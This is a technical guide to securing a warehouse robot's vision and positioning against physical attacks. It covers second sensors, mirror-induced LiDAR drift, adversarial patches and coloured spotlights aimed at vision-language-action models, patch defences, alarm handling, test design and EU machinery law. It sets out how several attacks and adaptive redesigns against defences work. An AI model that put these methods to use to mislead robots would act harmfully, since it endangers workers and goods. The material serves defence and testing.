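Depth alone identified only 40% of objects in clutter, so ignoring colour whenever an attack seems likely wouldn't solve the problem. A ball and an orange have the same shape, as do a tissue box and a cereal box. Depth may matter more than colour for grasping, since Xie and colleagues argue that grasp networks respond more strongly to it. A robot could therefore use depth to decide where to put its fingers safely, and a label or barcode to decide whether it has the right box.

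### Camera with IMU

Ebine and colleagues recommend using an IMU to defend against their sliding projection, because an IMU measures rotation and acceleration, which projected light can't cause. This defense works best against false turns. If the camera software calculates that a parked robot is turning at 13 degrees a second, even a poor gyroscope that drifts by 5 degrees a minute will reveal the error within a fraction of a second.

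False sideways movement is harder to detect, because an accelerometer gives the same reading at rest as at a constant speed. If a projected pattern suddenly starts to slide, the camera images imply a sudden acceleration that the IMU didn't measure. But if the pattern accelerates at only 0.02 m/s² and the accelerometer's uncertainty is 0.05 m/s², the two readings are compatible, and after 30 seconds the calculated position is wrong by 9 metres. A pattern that was already moving when the robot switched on might not cause any conflict.

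An IMU is also a poor substitute for a camera that the robot has rejected. An acceleration error b causes a position error of

b × t² / 2

which for b = 0.05 is 2.5 centimetres after one second, 10 after two and 2.5 metres after ten. Tracking software normally widens its consistency test as this uncertainty grows. With a limit of 3 standard deviations, it would accept a false camera position 7.5 metres away after ten seconds. The robot should therefore stop within a second or two instead of waiting for the camera to agree again. Wheel encoders, which count the turns of the wheels, help much more on a ground robot because their error grows with distance, not with time.

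The two sensors can also fail together, since sound or vibration can disturb both.

### Several cameras, and touch

A second camera helps against damage or glare at one lens, but much less against a patch that both cameras can see. A network also may not use the extra view well. In the *Phantom Menace* tests, the models with several cameras mostly failed on the real arm.

Touch sensors share fewer weaknesses with a camera, since no pattern, lamp or mirror affects them, but they measure nothing until contact. Suppose false depth puts the top of a box 3 centimetres too low. A gripper descending at 10 centimetres a second would press into the lid for 0.3 seconds. If a touch sensor stops the arm within 50 milliseconds, the arm travels only 5 millimetres too far. That may save the box, but the gripper would still have hit a hand in the same place. Once the fingers have closed, the robot can rely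 on the checks on finger opening and weight.

### MirrorDrift: when the LiDAR is wrong

Posters and projected patterns don't affect a robot that relies on LiDAR for its position, but mirrors can. When a laser pulse hits a mirror, it reflects onto another surface and returns by the same path, so the LiDAR records that surface as if it were behind the mirror. These false measurements, called ghost points, come from the sensor's own light, so defences that reject pulses from other sources don't remove them.

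Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorDrift*, swung a mirror slowly from side to side next to a robot's route. If the mirror turns by an angle θ between two scans, a ghost point at distance r moves by

2 × r × sin θ

Turning the mirror by half a degree moves a ghost point at 10 metres by 17 centimetres. LiDAR SLAM calculates the robot's movement by fitting each scan to earlier ones, so when many ghost points shift together, the calculated position shifts with them. The mirror has to turn slowly because the software discards points that jump too far between scans as bad matches.

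The researchers tested three SLAM programs, two of which also use an IMU. For the physical test, they used an electric wheelchair with a LiDAR that recognises its own pulses.

| Program | Uses an IMU | Error in simulation, no mirror | Error in simulation, mirror in a random place | Error in simulation, mirror in a chosen place | Error outdoors, mirror in a chosen place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
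| KISS-ICP | No | 0.06 m | 0.43 m | 3.31 m | 6.03 m |
| FAST-LIO2 | Yes | 0.20 m | 0.43 m | 2.29 m | 3.46 m |
| GLIM | Yes | 0.21 m | 0.55 m | 2.90 m | 4.77 m |

The two programs with an IMU had smaller errors than KISS-ICP, but they also differ from it in other ways. Errors of more than 3 metres would still be far too large for a warehouse aisle. In simulation, blocking the LiDAR's view without creating ghost points hardly increased the errors.

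The attack requires knowing the robot's route, and choosing the mirror's position lost most of its benefit when the robot passed more than 3 metres away. Outdoors, someone had to move the mirror by hand because of the wind. A full-length mirror swinging beside an aisle would also attract attention. However, a glass door or a pallet wrapped in shiny film could produce ghost points by accident.

A camera may be the wrong sensor to add here, because a mirror also reflects ordinary light. A camera beside the LiDAR would show the same reflected shelves, apparently at the same distance behind the glass, so both sensors could detect a room that doesn't exist. Nagata and colleagues recommend satellite positioning or wheel odometry instead, but only wheel odometry is an option indoors.

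### Choosing a second sensor

Shared causes of failure usually matter more than how reliable the second sensor is on its own. Suppose the camera gives a dangerous error in 1% of situations, and one in ten of those errors has a cause that also corrupts the LiDAR. In the rest, the LiDAR fails independently 1% of the time. The chance that both are wrong is

0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011

or about 11 in 10,000. Buying a LiDAR that fails half as often lowers this only to about 10.5. Halving the share of common causes lowers it to about 6. If the two sensors had no causes in common, it would be 1.

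A buyer can use this to compare sensors in five steps:

1. Name the error that would do harm, such as a missed person, a wrong distance or a wrong position. A sensor that can't measure the quantity in question is no help, however different its physics.
2. Go through the threat table for the robot and mark every cause that would affect both the camera and the candidate. Include shared cables, power supplies, clocks and mountings.
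3. Check that the candidate is precise enough to contradict the camera before the error does damage. A LiDAR accurate to 3 centimetres can't confirm a grasp that needs half a centimetre.
4. Add up the full cost, including calibration, computing power and the stops that false alarms will cause.
5. Decide what the robot will do when the sensors disagree, and what it can still do safely with each one alone.

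The table applies these steps to the warehouse robot. The costs are rough comparisons.

| Second sensor | What it can check | What may corrupt it along with the camera | Cost | What the robot can do with it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and joint sensors | Distance driven, position of the arm | Very little; wheels can slip | Usually already fitted | Creep a few metres, withdraw the arm |
| IMU | Turns and sudden movements | Sound, vibration | Low | Brake in a straight line |
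| Second camera, mounted well apart | Damage or glare at one lens | Patches, signs, dim light | Low | Most tasks, more slowly |
| Depth camera | Flat pictures of objects, distance | Glare, mirrors, clear film | Moderate | Avoid obstacles, but not read labels |
| LiDAR | Free space, distance, position | Mirrors, glass, specially shaped objects | High | Drive slowly and stop for anything solid |
| Touch and force sensors | Contact, grip, weight | Very little | Low to moderate | Stop and release |

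The fallback needs its own design, because a network trained with two sensors may perform badly when one is switched off. *UniBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector built to keep working when the camera or the LiDAR is missing. A sensor that sends false data is less obvious than a missing one, so a consistency test has to identify it before the detector can ignore it.

The warehouse robot already has wheel and joint sensors, so the first step should be to compare their readings with the camera's. If the robot still needs a LiDAR, the buyer should ask the supplier to demonstrate the fallback by covering the camera, then by feeding the software old pictures while the robot drives. The second test is harder to pass because the pictures look normal, and only their disagreement with the other sensors shows that they are old.

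## Training, filtering and detecting attacks

A second sensor can reveal that a picture is wrong, but it doesn't make the vision model harder to mislead. An engineer can do that by retraining the model on attacked pictures or cleaning each picture before it reaches the model. Some attacks will still get through, so the robot also needs a way to detect them and a safe response to an alarm. The hardest test for any of these defences is a new attack designed to get around it by someone who knows how the defence works.

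### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. The first designs an attack against the model in its current state. The second adjusts the model's weights w so that it gives the right answer y anyway:

minimise over w: E[max over δ of L(f_w(x + δ), y)]

Here δ is the change to picture x, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training pictures. Most of the computing goes into searching for δ. If the search takes ten steps, training takes roughly 11 times as much computing as usual.

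Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, introduced the EDPA patch and a cheaper defence that retrains only the image encoder. They kept a frozen copy E₀ of the original encoder and trained the new encoder E to minimise

½ × ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ × ‖E(v with patch) − E₀(v)‖²

where v is a clean picture. The first term keeps the encoding of clean pictures as it was. The second pulls the encoding of a patched picture back to that of the clean one. They started a new patch every 1,000 steps, so the encoder couldn't simply learn to ignore one pattern.

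In LIBERO, the retraining cut OpenVLA's average failure rate under EDPA from 100% to 66% and raised its failure rate on clean pictures by only 1.6 percentage points. With the patch, the retrained model failed 39% of the tasks that vary the objects' positions but 91% of the long tasks, where the remaining errors have more time to build up.

*VLAGuard* describes a patch that this retraining hardly stops. When a VLA model computes a movement, it gives each part of the picture a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. A patch that attracts 0.7 of the attention leaves 0.3 for the gripper, the object and everything else. The model with Xu and colleagues' encoder failed 97% of the time against a patch designed to attract attention.

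*VLAGuard* trains the encoder so that the model's attention on a patched picture matches a frozen copy's attention on the clean picture, both at each moment and in how it shifts over time. Other training terms preserve the encoding and the local structure of important objects. The method doesn't detect attacks, and it adds no computation while the robot works. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 25.9% of the time against patches redesigned with full access to the new encoder, compared with 23.3% on clean pictures. Without the term that matches attention at each moment, it failed 87.5% of the time.

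The redesigned patch did hardly more damage than a random one, which gave a failure rate of 24.1%. Either the defence is very strong or the search for a new patch got stuck. The redesigned patches were also designed to attract attention, which is what the training defends against. A tester should try patches designed to have other effects, such as disturbing the internal action states, and restart the search many times.

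The tests on a real arm were unusually large, with 500 attempts under each condition. The original model succeeded in 72% of attempts without a patch and 23% with a printed one. With the patch, Xu and colleagues' retraining raised success to 41% and *VLAGuard* raised it to 67%. These results are better evidence than the training results from *Phantom Menace*, which come only from simulation. But the researchers didn't run the protected models on the real arm without a patch, so it is unknown how much the protection reduces the arm's success in normal work.

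### How training can make a robot colour-blind

A model can also resist an attack by ignoring the information that the attack corrupts, as Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* when they protected robots against coloured spotlights. Their attack searched for the most damaging height, colour, strength and beam width of a fixed lamp, without access to the model's internals. On three sets of simulated tasks, it cut the success rate of SmolVLA, a small VLA model, from 58–89% to zero. Even random spotlights cut it to 8–22%.

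One defence is to vary the colours and brightness of the training pictures. This restored success under the attack to between 47% and 93%, close to the normal rates, but the model learned to ignore colour. If the same ball appears red, blue, green and yellow in training while the correct movement stays the same, colour no longer helps to predict the movement.

Watanabe and colleagues exposed the problem by running both models on grey pictures. On one set of tasks, the ordinary model's score fell from 89% to 10%, while the retrained one scored about 90% with or without colour. The benchmark had hidden the retrained model's loss of colour information because its tasks rarely require a robot to tell identical shapes apart by colour.

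They then trained a third model with the hue fixed, varying only saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The table shows how often each version succeeded on a real arm. Each cell covers 40 attempts with one ball or 80 with two.

| Task and light | Ordinary training | Hue varied | Hue fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the only ball, normal light | 67.5% | 77.5% | 85% |
| Pick up the only ball, spotlight | 0% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
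| Pick the red or blue ball as told, normal light | 78.8% | 48.8% | 95% |
| Pick the red or blue ball as told, spotlight | 21.3% | 37.5% | 88.8% |

The two defences looked equally good on the first task. But with two balls and normal light, the model trained on varied hues did worse than the unprotected one, and 90% of its failures came from grasping the wrong colour. In a warehouse that marks urgent boxes with red tags, this defence would cause mistakes even if no attack ever came.

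Fixing the hue doesn't help much if a model is already poor at colours. In normal light, π0.5 followed the colour instruction in 47.5% of attempts with ordinary training and 51.3% with the hue fixed. The attack used a lamp that never changed, so a tester should also try moving and flickering lights. The tester should also search for a new lamp setting against each retrained model.

The same check works for other defences. After any retraining, the tester should remove one kind of information at a time, such as colour, fine print or one camera's image, and see whether the success rate falls on tasks that need it. If it doesn't, the model has stopped using that information.

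### Compression and blurring

Filtering the picture is the defence that takes the least work because it doesn't require changing the model. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. JPEG compression splits the picture into small blocks and rounds off their finest detail. Both can weaken faint adversarial noise. For example, if an attack independently raises or lowers the brightness of each of nine neighbouring pixels by 2 levels, averaging them typically leaves a change of about 0.7 levels.

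A printed patch is much harder to filter out. If it consists of coloured squares 10 pixels wide, blurring over 3 by 3 pixels changes only the squares' edges and leaves 64 of the 100 pixels in each square unchanged. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) write in *Detect and Suppress* that JPEG compression and blurring give only limited protection against the attacks in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. An attacker who knows about the filter can also account for it by testing each candidate patch on filtered pictures.

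Filtering also damages details a robot needs. If a barcode has dark and light bars 2 pixels wide, averaging over 3 pixels cuts its contrast to a third. Blurring removes corners that SLAM needs. Filtering is a reasonable extra protection for a recognition model whose input an attacker might alter digitally, but a poor defence against a sticker on a box.

### Masking with a guarantee

Covering a patch removes its effect completely, but the patch's location is unknown. Early certified defences such as PatchGuard avoided this problem by using networks in which each feature depends on a small area of the picture, so a patch could corrupt only a few features. This restriction made the networks much less accurate. They classified about 55% of images correctly on ImageNet, a large public photo collection, compared with 80% to 90% for ordinary networks.

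*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a method of defending any classifier against patch attacks. It applies a set of masks to the image, one at a time. The masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one covers the whole patch. Suppose a patch makes the classifier call a box a bag. With 36 masks, the classifier might still answer "bag" for 34, "drum" for one that covers half the patch, and "box" for the one that covers all of it.

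The software then checks each minority answer by adding a second mask. If the first mask already covers the patch, the answer stays "box" wherever the second mask goes, so the software accepts it. The software rejects "drum" because one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the answer.

If the classifier gives the right label on a clean picture under every pair of masks, then provably no patch that fits under one mask can change the final answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. With 36 masks, this means checking 36 × 37/2 = 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself. On ImageNet, the method classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture.

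The size limit matters because a patch fills more of the picture as the robot approaches. With the example camera's focal length of 640 pixels, a 10-centimetre sticker covers 2% of a 640 by 480 picture from 82 centimetres away and more than 5% from half a metre. The guarantee therefore no longer applies by the time the arm is about to reach.

Masks can also hide what the robot has to read. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, could certify at most 4.8% of traffic signs with a normally trained classifier, because one mask could cover the digits of a speed limit. Against actual patches, the defence lowered one network's accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6%. Training that network on masked pictures raised the certified share to 60% and accuracy under attack to 85.7%, but lowered the defended network's accuracy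 on clean pictures from 96.1% to 93.7%. Boxes that differ only in a printed code would cause the same problem, and no training can recover a code that the mask hides completely.

Some newer methods need fewer checks. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) use one round of masks in *CertMask* and report certifying 75.5% of ImageNet pictures against a 2% patch. Their masks cover every possible patch position exactly k times, and when the answers disagree, the software accepts a label that appears exactly k times. This rule may be vulnerable to an attacker who controls the answers under the other masks and tries to make a wrong label appear exactly k times too. Xiang and colleagues added their second round because one round makes it hard to tell the right answer from manipulated ones. Lyu and colleagues' theorems concern how many masks it takes to cover a patch, so a buyer should ask for a test against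 an attacker who targets the voting rule.

Certifying clean test pictures also gives little assurance about the picture the robot has just taken, which may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *MRCert* that the usual check can never certify such a picture if the patch changes the classifier's answer, because the masked and unmasked answers then differ. By using up to four masks at once, they certified 35.1% of ImageNet pictures containing a patch 16 pixels wide.

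### Certifying movements

A VLA model's movements always change slightly when a mask hides part of the scene, so requiring them to match exactly is too strict. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a tolerance from measurements of how much they change on clean pictures. The software looks for a first mask for which adding any second mask changes the movement by no more than the tolerance. The robot then carries out the movement calculated with the first mask alone. An attempt counts as certified only if every decision passes this test.

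In simulated patch attacks, the four protected models completed 84% to 94% of tasks on average, and completed 62% to 94% with a certificate. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts without a patch, 4 with a patch, and 6 with both the patch and the defence. Only 3 of those 6 successes had a certificate. The difference between 4 and 6 successes could easily be due to chance.

The certificate guarantees only that each movement is close to one the model would have chosen with the patch covered. That movement may still be wrong, because the masks might hide the object. The researchers set the tolerance so that up to half of attempts without an attack could go uncertified. When no mask passes, the software picks the best candidate it has found and the robot carries it out anyway. If the robot stopped instead, it could abandon up to half of its attempts even when there was no attack.

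Computing time is another obstacle. With 64 masks, a number the researchers tried, the software runs the model 66 times per decision if the first mask passes, and more than 4,000 times in the worst case. At a tenth of a second per run, the best case would take 6.6 seconds unless several processors shared the work.

### Detecting an attack

A detector lets the robot work normally until something looks wrong. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* describes one that uses the robot's own body as a reference. The software uses the joint angles and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the picture, then finds the areas that the model encodes as robot arm. If the model encodes a patch in the far corner as an arm, the two locations don't match, and the software masks the areas that contribute most to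 the mismatch.

The researchers tried two attacks designed to evade the check. One preserved the model's encoding of the real arm, and the other kept the disagreement small. Both did less damage than the original attacks. But a patch that only disguises the target object might leave the arm's encoding intact and pass the check. Knocking the camera out of position could also cause a false alarm on every image until someone recalibrates it.

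Horiba and colleagues found a feature inside the model that becomes active when a patch is in view, and trained a small classifier to raise an alarm. The software then weakens that feature until the alarm ends. When a patch appeared ten times during each attempt, the detector caught 85% of its appearances and raised false alarms on 0.71% of clean pictures. The defense raised π0.5's success rate only from 26% to 32%.

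Better detection wouldn't have helped much, because success was 29% when the researchers told the software exactly when the patch was present. The weak point was the software's response to the patch. Leaving that response on all the time cut success on clean pictures from 54% to 35%. The researchers didn't test patches designed to evade the detector.

### Why a 1% error rate is too high

A detector that wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of clean pictures sounds accurate. At 30 pictures a second, it raises

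30 × 60 × 0.01 = 18 false alarms a minute

or 8,640 in an eight-hour shift. Even a rate of 0.71% would give more than 6,000. To get down to one false alarm per shift, the error rate would have to be about one in 864,000. A test on a few dozen ordinary scenes, such as the one for AoR's texture detector, can't show that a detector is that reliable.

The usual remedy for false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. This helps less when false alarms are caused by glare, because glare that triggers the detector in one picture is usually still there in the next. If false alarms in different pictures were independent, three in a row would occur about once in a million pictures, or slightly less than once a shift.

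If each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the alarms come in runs averaging five, so the 8,640 alarms form 1,728 runs. A run lasts at least three pictures with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the robot would still react falsely about 1,106 times per shift, over a thousand times as often as if the alarms were independent.

To get below one, it would have to wait for 35 alarms in a row. That takes more than a second, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel over a metre in that time. This rule would also miss nearly every attack, because a detector that independently catches 85% of attacked pictures catches 35 in a row only about 0.3% of the time. Requiring only 25 alarms in the last 35 pictures, for example, would catch far more attacks, but long runs of glare would also meet that threshold.

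Combining evidence with different causes of error helps more, such as a view from another angle or a distance from another sensor. The tester should record several ordinary work shifts at the site, including conditions such as low sun and shiny packaging, and count both the single pictures that trigger false alarms and the separate runs of false alarms.

### What the robot should do after an alarm

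The right response to an alarm depends on how much a false one disrupts the robot's work. If the robot drives at half speed for two seconds after each of the 1,106 false alarms, it loses about 18 minutes per shift. If it stops for 30 seconds each time, the stops alone would take more than nine hours. The robot should therefore start with a response that loses little time and move to a more drastic one only if the evidence grows.

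| Response | What it gains | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Half the speed gives twice as many pictures per metre and a quarter of the braking distance | The robot is still heading for the wrong place |
| Look from another angle | Glare moves, and a flat patch often weakens | An object with a pattern on all sides; no room to move the arm |
| Use another sensor | The robot can finish a simple movement or withdraw | The same cause affects both sensors, or the sensor can't measure what the task needs |
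| Stop | No new movement based on a false picture | Standing still is dangerous, or the attacker wants a stop |

The robot should use its joint sensors to control its move to another viewing angle, since the camera images may be corrupted. It should back away from the shelf first, because moving sideways with the gripper between two boxes could knock them down.

Stopping is usually safe for an empty robot in a wide aisle but dangerous in front of a fire exit or in the path of a forklift. If stopping cuts the power, a suction gripper may drop its box. If it freezes the arm, a gripper that has closed on someone's hand keeps squeezing. A drone that holds its position by camera can't simply stop in the air when its images are false. The engineer therefore needs to define a safe stop for each stage of the task. For example, the robot could lower the box, open the gripper, or back out along the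 path it has just driven while a distance sensor checks that the path is still clear.

An attacker may also want the robot to stop, either to block an aisle or to steal its load in a quiet corner. Xiang and colleagues point out that if a defence only raises an alarm and withholds its prediction, an attacker can trigger that response every time. A patch that sets off the detector is then as useful to this attacker as one that fools the model, and may be easier to design.

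The robot can limit this by moving to a visible spot where it blocks nothing, then sending its position and the suspicious picture to a person. If several robots raise alarms at the same shelf, the dispatch system should send them elsewhere until somebody has checked the shelf for a patch. A remote operator shouldn't simply press "continue", because they may be looking at the same false picture.

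## Testing the whole robot and judging the result

A robot can pass a separate test of each function and still hit a shelf, because errors in position, depth and grasping add up. The final test therefore has to cover the whole robot with its defences switched on. Before the test starts, the tester should freeze the software version and write down the pass criteria, so that nobody can adjust either to suit the results.

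### Five conditions in three stages

The tester repeats the same task under five conditions. These invented success rates show why all five are necessary:

| Condition | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered scene | 95% | 94% |
| Natural corruption, such as glare or a dirty lens | 90% | 90% |
| Random patch | 85% | 85% |
| Patch designed against the undefended robot | 50% | 80% |
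| Patch redesigned against the defence | – | 55% |

The designed patch lowers the undefended robot's performance by 45 percentage points, but a random patch lowers it by 10, so the design accounts for 35. The defence seems to recover 30 of them, but it recovers only 5 once the attacker redesigns the patch.

Someone other than the defence's developer should redesign the attack, with full knowledge of the defence, a fixed amount of time and several fresh starts. The tester should also mix the order of the test conditions, because daylight and battery charge change during the day.

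The first stage uses recorded images, so a computer can try thousands of cases overnight and give every software version the same pictures. These tests can show that an attack hides a box or shifts the calculated position, but not whether the robot would recover, because the next picture stays the same whatever the robot does.

Closed-loop simulation also shows how corrupted images affect the robot's actions, without the risk of damaging hardware in a collision. But the result depends on how well the simulator reproduces light, camera exposure and friction. The models in the *Phantom Menace* tests, for example, did far better in simulation than on the real arm.

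The last stage uses the real robot in a fenced area, with foam boxes, a dummy in place of a person and an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the cameras. It is the only stage with real light and contact, but it allows far fewer attempts. The first runs should be slow, but the final ones have to be at working speed, because a slow robot takes more pictures per metre and has more time to correct itself.

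In the fenced area, the tester should also run some of the cases that the robot passed in simulation. Testing only the failures there would miss attacks that fail in simulation but work on the real robot.

### What ordinary faults do to robot policies

Natural corruption can stop a robot as thoroughly as an attack can. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) describes about 196,000 simulated attempts by six policies in an extended version of the LIBERO simulator. The table gives the range of the six policies' average success rates.

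| Disturbance | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 93–99% |
| Target object partly or wholly hidden in the pictures | 81–93% |
| Gripper or point of contact hidden | 16–72% |
| One camera's view missing or replaced | 10–29% |
| One camera's pictures delayed, frozen or replayed | 17–35% |
| Task needs a different action, such as opening a closed container first | 37–46% |

The apparent robustness in the second row is probably misleading, because the policies had learned where objects usually stand and could often reach for the target without seeing it. A warehouse robot trained the same way might still reach for the usual spot after somebody had moved the box. A tester can check for this by moving the box and leaving a different one in its place.

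The fifth row also matters for security, because an attacker may be able to delay one camera's images. In 200 attempts on a real arm, two of the policies were again very sensitive to missing or contradictory views, while the effect of old images varied with the task and the model. Those attempts covered two tasks and at least four kinds of disturbance, so each combination had roughly a dozen attempts.

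The test should also include a camera that has been knocked out of position. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), modest changes, especially to the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position, cut success from 95% to below 30%.

A robot's success rate can also collapse between one level of image damage and the next. On one set of tasks in *StableVLA* (2026), a policy succeeded in 50% of attempts at the third of five levels of image noise and in 0.6% at the fourth, so a test that stopped at the third level would have missed the collapse.

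### Searching for the point of failure

A scale from 1 to 5 doesn't tell an operator when to stop the robot. In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny and colleagues use physical units instead: metres of visibility for fog, millimetres per hour for rain, and speed and exposure time for motion blur. In fog with visibility V, the share of light from a surface at distance d that still reaches the camera is

t = exp(−3.912 × d/V)

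When an object's distance d equals the visibility V, only 2% of its light reaches the camera. With a visibility of 20 metres, 38% of the light from a shelf 5 metres away gets through, and the fog's grey makes up the rest of the pixel.

Their program then searches for the level of corruption at which a SLAM system fails. It tests both ends of a range, then the middle, and keeps halving the part in which a pass turns into a failure. For ORB-SLAM3 in a night scene with fog, they defined failure as a position error above 1.5 metres. The program needed eight trials to place the limit between 24 and 21 metres of visibility, while a step-by-step sweep would need 37. Over those 3 metres the error jumped from 0.3 to 28 metres. Another SLAM system, Photo-SLAM, kept tracking when 45% of the pictures were missing at random but lost tracking at 47%. An operator can use such a limit, with a safety margin,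 to decide when the robot must slow down or stop.

The search assumes that every level beyond the first failure also fails, which isn't always true. DROID-SLAM, a learned system, had a smaller error with heavy dirt on the lens than with moderate dirt. The tester should therefore try a few more levels on either side of the limit.

Hefny and colleagues compared seven SLAM systems, and none was best throughout. Combined faults were often much worse than single ones. For a system called GigaSLAM, severe rain raised the error from 0.27 to 0.79 metres, and the same rain with motion blur raised it to 8.2. Three of the systems ran on an indoor recording with simulated lens damage:

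| System and camera | Undamaged lens | Severe dirt | Severe crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3, RGB-D | 1.0 cm | 6.0 cm | 17.1 cm |
| MASt3R-SLAM, single RGB | 1.7 cm | 2.2 cm | 8.8 cm |
| DROID-SLAM, single RGB | 11.4 cm | 12.1 cm | 10.9 cm |

An acceptance limit should be set in centimetres, not as a percentage of the normal error. The crack multiplied ORB-SLAM3's error by 17, by far the largest relative increase, but ORB-SLAM3 with a dirty lens was still more accurate than DROID-SLAM with a clean one. The table isn't a fair comparison of the programs, because they used different cameras. Each figure is also an average of only three runs.

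### Does artificial bad weather lead to the right choice?

Software added all that damage to clean recordings, so the results could mislead a buyer choosing between two systems. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) tested this with ORB-SLAM2 and two learned systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM. It compared results from 115 altered versions of one driving recording with those from real recordings made in rain, on a winter morning and in the evening.

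ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable route in only 62 of 101 attempts on altered recordings. The learned systems returned a route every time, but under the more realistic effects it was often more than 100 metres off. A single average error hides this difference, so the tester should first report how often tracking was lost, then the error of the runs that continued.

The kind of damage also decided which learned system looked better. With simple changes to the whole picture, such as brightness or noise, DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons. With effects that took the scene's depth or the physics of the camera into account, DROID-SLAM won all 33. It also won 14 of 15 with combined effects, which Thomas and colleagues then compared with the real recordings:

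| Real condition | Artificial counterpart | Better system, artificial | Better system, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain and changed contrast | DROID-SLAM by 18.0 m | DROID-SLAM by 16.4 m |
| Cloudy winter morning | Fog and changed contrast | DROID-SLAM by 2.3 m | DROID-SLAM by 5.2 m |
| Cloudy evening | Changed brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 5.5 m | DPVO by 10.9 m |

Two matches out of three are weak evidence that artificial weather works, because coin tosses would do at least as well half the time. The real recordings also came from different routes, and each condition had only one run. The evening result is more useful as a counterexample. Changing the brightness of a whole picture leaves out headlights, sensor noise and automatic exposure. For a warehouse, the tester should record in the actual dim aisle and in low sun at the loading door, and use artificially corrupted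 images to decide what else to look for.

Thomas and colleagues also shifted, rotated and rescaled each calculated route to fit the true one before measuring the error. This is normal when comparing single-camera systems, but a robot can't do it while driving, so its position error has to be measured on the warehouse's own map without any fitting.

### How little a small trial settles

If an attack succeeds with probability p, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 2.5% gives the upper end of the usual 95% interval after n attempts without a success:

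p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

After 0 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%. After 0 in 100, it could be as high as 3.6%. Bringing that upper limit below 1% takes 368 attempts with no successes, or about 12 hours of robot time at two minutes per attempt.

Comparing two conditions requires even more attempts. Suppose the robot succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts without a patch and in 6 of 10 with it. If the patch had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in the success rate from 90% to 80%, the tester needs about 200 attempts under each condition.

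These figures assume independent attempts. A tester learns little about other aisles from a hundred runs past the same patch in the same aisle, so ten runs in each of ten places are better. The interval also applies only to the attack tested, so a better patch could still succeed often even if this one failed a hundred times.

### Acceptance criteria for the warehouse robot

Each attempt should be recorded as completed, failed safely or failed dangerously. A robot that stops in front of a patched box without hurting anyone has failed safely. The limits below are examples for a robot with 30 centimetres of free space on each side and a gripper clearance of 1 centimetre. They apply under all five conditions unless the table names one.

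| Function | What to measure | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Approaches on which the robot detects the dummy too late to stop | 0 in 368 for each attack |
| Depth | Share of the box's surface with an error above 1 cm, at half a metre | 1%, or the robot doesn't reach |
| Position | Largest error on the warehouse map while moving; time from lost tracking to a stop | 15 cm; 1 second |
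| Grasping | Wrong boxes that the robot carries away; dropped boxes | 0 in 368; 1% |
| Whole robot | Collisions; time until it is working again or parked out of the way | 0 in 368; 2 minutes |
| Alarms | False alarms in normal work | 0 in four full shifts |
| Task success | Fall from the random patch to the redesigned attack | 10 percentage points |

Four shifts without a false alarm are just enough to conclude that the true rate is below one per shift. If the robot breaks only the last limit, the operator can still accept the robot, knowing that an attacker could slow the work down.

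An upper limit of 1% on the collision rate may be tolerable for a rare attack, but it is far too high for glare or dirt. The robot may meet these on every trip, and at 500 trips a day the limit would allow five collisions a day. Showing that a vision system misses a person less than once in a million trips would take about 3.7 million trips without a miss, so protecting people has to depend on the separate rule that stops the robot for anything solid. A draft standard, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), sets requirements for sensors that protect people.

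### What the law and the standards require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a robot that drives itself to work in a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. Two other passages concern attacks, but neither mentions deceptive sensor input.

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III, "protection against corruption", covers connected devices, hardware that transmits signals or data, software and stored data. The manufacturer has to protect whatever is critical for safety, and the machine has to collect evidence of changes to its software. These requirements cover the attacks in the last row of the threat table, altered images or a doctored update. They hardly apply to a patch stuck on a box, because it doesn't change the camera, the cable or the software.

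Section 1.2.1 is broader and requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation, where the circumstances and risks make this appropriate. An attack with a patch or a projector could fall under this wording. Each published demonstration makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that nobody could foresee such an attack. Until an authority or a court decides whether the wording covers these attacks, a careful manufacturer should include them in the risk assessment.

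A European standard, EN 50742, is meant to explain how to meet both sections. According to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, the final draft was out for a vote in October 2026, and its measures include access control, signed software and checks that messages are genuine. The scope of the earlier draft, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), covers interfaces, signals, software and data, but doesn't mention deceptive scenes. Checking that messages are genuine can prove that a picture came from the robot's own camera, but a label in that picture could still be false.

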